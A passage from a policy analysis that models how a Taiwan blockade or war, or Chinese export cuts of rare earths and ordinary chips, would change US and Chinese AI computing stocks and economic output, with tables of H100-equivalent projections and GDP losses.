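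Processors also have to be installed in servers. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. AMD's competing system depends on Taiwanese companies for packaging and server assembly. President Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by the end of his term, but according to the article, Taiwanese investment is unlikely to make a meaningful difference in time, partly because of shortages of labour and water.

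#### Why the American lead would last

If Nvidia and Google shipped nothing, Huawei would immediately overtake them in new supply, but China would take much longer to overtake the United States in installed computing power. The table is again in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Country and new supply | Start | Three months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, none | 32 | 31.2 | 28.8 | 23.3 |
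| United States, 4% of normal | 32 | 31.4 | 29.6 | 25.8 |
| United States, 15% of normal | 32 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| China, 880,000 a year | 3 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| China, 495,000 a year | 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

In the worst case for the United States and the best for China, American companies would still have almost five times as much computing power as China after three years. Failures shrink both countries' stocks by the same percentage, so China would have to close most of the initial gap of 29 million processors by adding new ones. At 880,000 a year, that would take about 14 years, counting failures among the new processors. American companies could keep their stock steady with only about 15% of their normal supply.

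Still, the United States would lose far more than China compared with a future without a crisis. At the 2026 rate of supply, its stock would reach 86 million in three years, so a complete stoppage over that period would leave it with 73% less computing power. The lost processors would also be the best ones. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer hardware is better suited to the work.

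American companies could partly compensate by moving existing processors to more important uses. Epoch AI points out that the leading AI companies use only part of the world's AI computing power. But cloud companies use much of the rest to serve other customers, who would lose services if those processors were moved.

China's factories might not run normally either. In a war, the United States and its allies would probably cut China off as in crisis one, which would end foreign memory supplies and servicing. Even without that response, a blockade could deprive Huawei of the CPUs and network switches it is thought to get from TSMC. Beijing seems to be preparing for this. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using TSMC and other overseas foundries for their advanced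 chips.

### What a blockade or war would cost

How long Taiwan's plants stayed closed would depend on the kind of conflict. For the German Marshall Fund's *If China Attacks Taiwan*, experts assessed what China would lose in two situations between 2026 and 2030. One is a major war. In the other, China tries to quarantine Taiwan's main ports for several weeks after deadly clashes at sea and in the air, and American warships escort commercial vessels through without incident. If such a quarantine stopped chip production for six weeks, American companies would receive about 2.4 million fewer H100-equivalents, equal to 8% of their stock. They could probably make up most of the shortfall within a year.

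CSIS has tested longer conflicts in war games. *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) describes 24 games of a Chinese invasion set in 2026. Taiwan usually survived, but the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. *Lights Out?* (2025) describes 26 games of a blockade and found that energy was Taiwan's greatest weakness, since its natural gas would run out in less than two weeks. Chip plants need constant power, so a blockade could close them without damaging them. They could then reopen much sooner than plants wrecked in a war.

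The best-known economic estimates come from Bloomberg Economics. In February 2026 it modelled five scenarios, from war to rapprochement, and estimated that a US–China war over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output (Insurance Journal, 2026). A blockade would cost about 5% of world output, according to a Bloomberg forecast cited by Chatham House. The table shows the first-year losses from a war reported in Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*.

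| Economy | Loss of GDP |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% |
| South Korea | 23% |
| Japan | 14.7% |
| China | 11% |
| European Union | 10.9% |
| India | 8% |
| United States | 6.6% |
| United Kingdom | 6.1% |

About two-thirds of South Korea's loss seems to come from chips and the rest from trade and finance. Bloomberg also estimates that iPhone sales could fall by 90% and worldwide smartphone sales by as much as 80%, and that Chinese companies such as Xiaomi and Oppo would be among those hurt. It considers a war unlikely and a blockade very unlikely.

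Such estimates are sensitive to their assumptions. Bloomberg's earlier estimate, from 2024, was about $10 trillion and combined models of chip shortages, trade barriers and falling financial markets. According to The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, Bloomberg traced chips through the economy with OECD data from 2018 and assumed that output of advanced electronics would fall by 60% in a blockade and 85% in a war. The loss would be smaller if other plants could replace more of Taiwan's chips than Bloomberg assumed. Chatham House is pessimistic about that, because companies that switch chips must change their software and have the product certified again. The 2026 estimate could also be too low, since it leaves out shortages of Chinese minerals and a fall in AI investment.

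Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. Bloomberg's 5% would be about $5.5 trillion, but the two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Rhodium counted only the activity that a blockade would disrupt directly and left out other countries' responses and any knock-on effects.

China's economy would therefore lose more than that of the United States, although American AI companies would lose more than Chinese ones. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It traced chips through input-output tables, modelled both a shock in Taiwan and a break in trade between the two countries, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip shortages as the United States.

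Making more AI processors would do little to reduce China's economic loss. All the Ascends Huawei makes in 2026 are worth about $28 billion at late-2026 prices. An 11% fall in China's roughly $20 trillion economy would be $2.2 trillion, about 80 times as much. Most of that loss would come from lost trade and from factories lacking other kinds of chips, which Ascends can't replace.

### Crisis three: China withholds rare earths and ordinary chips

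In the third crisis, Beijing stops exports of materials and ordinary chips. Car factories would probably be in trouble within weeks, as they were in 2025. Chip plants would have more time, because they use small amounts of these materials and many have stockpiles.

*New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use. Even the smaller share matters, because a plant needs every one of its inputs. In 2024, according to IBISWorld, China supplied 94% of US imports of yttrium, which protects the inside of etching machines, and 47.5% of the rare earths that South Korean chipmakers used.

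Suppose every plant holds a six-month stock of a material, China stops exporting it, and other suppliers can't increase their deliveries. A plant that gets 94% of the material from China would run out after 6.4 months, while one that gets 47.5% from China would last 12.6 months because deliveries from elsewhere would stretch its stock. With only one month's stock, the first plant would run out after about one month and the second after about two. Companies keep their stock levels secret, so the first serious losses could come at any time from a few weeks to a year after exports stopped.

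The limited restrictions since 2025 point towards the slower end. In October 2025, Beijing announced controls that would have covered foreign products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths. Foundries expected little immediate effect, according to TrendForce, and analysts were more worried that materials would gradually become scarce and that new machines would arrive late. But months after the truce, American companies were still struggling to get Chinese licences for scandium, which is used in 5G chips, and some suppliers were turning away new customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chipmakers still suffering from rare earth shortages, says report* (2026).

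A shortage of ordinary chips could delay AI servers sooner. Each server contains many cheap chips that regulate power and run its fans. An Nvidia rack holds almost $3 million worth of processors, but its maker can't ship it if one of these parts is missing. The United States, Europe, Japan and Taiwan all make similar chips, so most of the delay would come from approving substitutes, which would take a few months to a year.

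As an illustration, suppose processor output outside China is normal for six months, falls by 20% for the next 18 months, and then recovers.

| | Three months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| American stock without a crisis, millions of H100-equivalents | 36.4 | 49.8 | 86.3 |
| American stock if China withholds supplies | 36.4 | 47.7 | 80.0 |

The United States would have 7% less computing power after three years, compared with 73% less if Taiwan's plants stopped. In this crisis, China therefore threatens car, electronics and weapons factories more than American AI.

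China's threat to cut off rare earth exports would weaken as buyers found other suppliers, though perhaps slowly. USCC notes that after China suspended rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, the world became even more dependent on Chinese refineries. A complete stoppage would give governments much stronger reasons to pay for new refineries than that brief suspension did.

Washington and its allies would probably retaliate with the measures from crisis one. Those take effect slowly, since China would still have most of its computing power after a year and its factories would deteriorate gradually. China would therefore have the advantage in the first months, while foreign factories were short of parts and Chinese AI services still ran. The advantage would shift to the United States after two or three years if new refineries had opened and Chinese chipmakers had run out of spare parts.

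### What changes if China makes more

The last table varies Huawei's output without foreign memory, which is 495,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. It assumes that output changes when the crisis starts and then stays constant, and that China starts with the same 3 million.

| | Half | As in 2026 | Double | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's yearly output | 250,000 | 495,000 | 990,000 | 4.95 million |
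| Crisis one: China's stock after three years | 2.9 million | 3.7 million | 5.2 million | 17 million |
| Crisis two: share of Nvidia's output that matches Huawei's | 1.1% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 22% |
| Crisis two: years to match the American stock if the United States gets no new processors | 25 | 19 | 13 | 5 |
| Crisis three: direct effect on foreign factories | None | None | None | None |

Domestic output makes the most difference in crisis one. At half the 2026 level, Huawei could not make enough processors to replace those that fail, so China's stock would slowly shrink. At double the 2026 level, the stock would grow by more than two-thirds in three years, and China would have much less to fear from a cut-off. At ten times the 2026 level, China could keep expanding its AI services without foreign suppliers, but after three years it would still have only a fifth as much computing power as the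 United States.

These gains depend on the factories continuing to run. If output halved each year after the first, China would have 3.1 million H100-equivalents after three years, or 3.9 million if it had started with twice the output. Keeping today's factories running normally would leave it with 3.7 million, so replacing foreign spare parts and chemicals could be worth almost as much to China as doubling its output.

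In crisis two, halving or doubling Huawei's output would not change the result, because a few thousand wafers a month from Arizona would still be enough for Nvidia to stay ahead in new supply, if someone could package the dies. A tenfold increase would matter, because Nvidia would then need more than a fifth of its normal output to keep up. Even then, China would need about five years to match the American stock, or more than nine if the United States kept 15% of its normal supply.

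China would need time to increase its output tenfold, and the American stock would grow in the meantime. Epoch AI's optimistic estimate of Chinese output in 2030 is 12–18 million H100-equivalents, far more than ten times the 2026 level. But Epoch AI also expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million in 2028. If 72% of those went to the United States, that year alone would add more than twice the American stock of 32 million assumed here. At the start of a crisis in 2029 or 2030, China would therefore be making far more processors but would face a much larger gap with the United States.

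In crisis three, extra output would help China only by letting it withstand retaliation for longer. If output were half the 2026 level, China's computing power would start shrinking as soon as the allies responded, and Beijing would have more reason to settle early. If output were double the 2026 level, its AI sector could hold out for several years, but lost exports would probably force a decision sooner.
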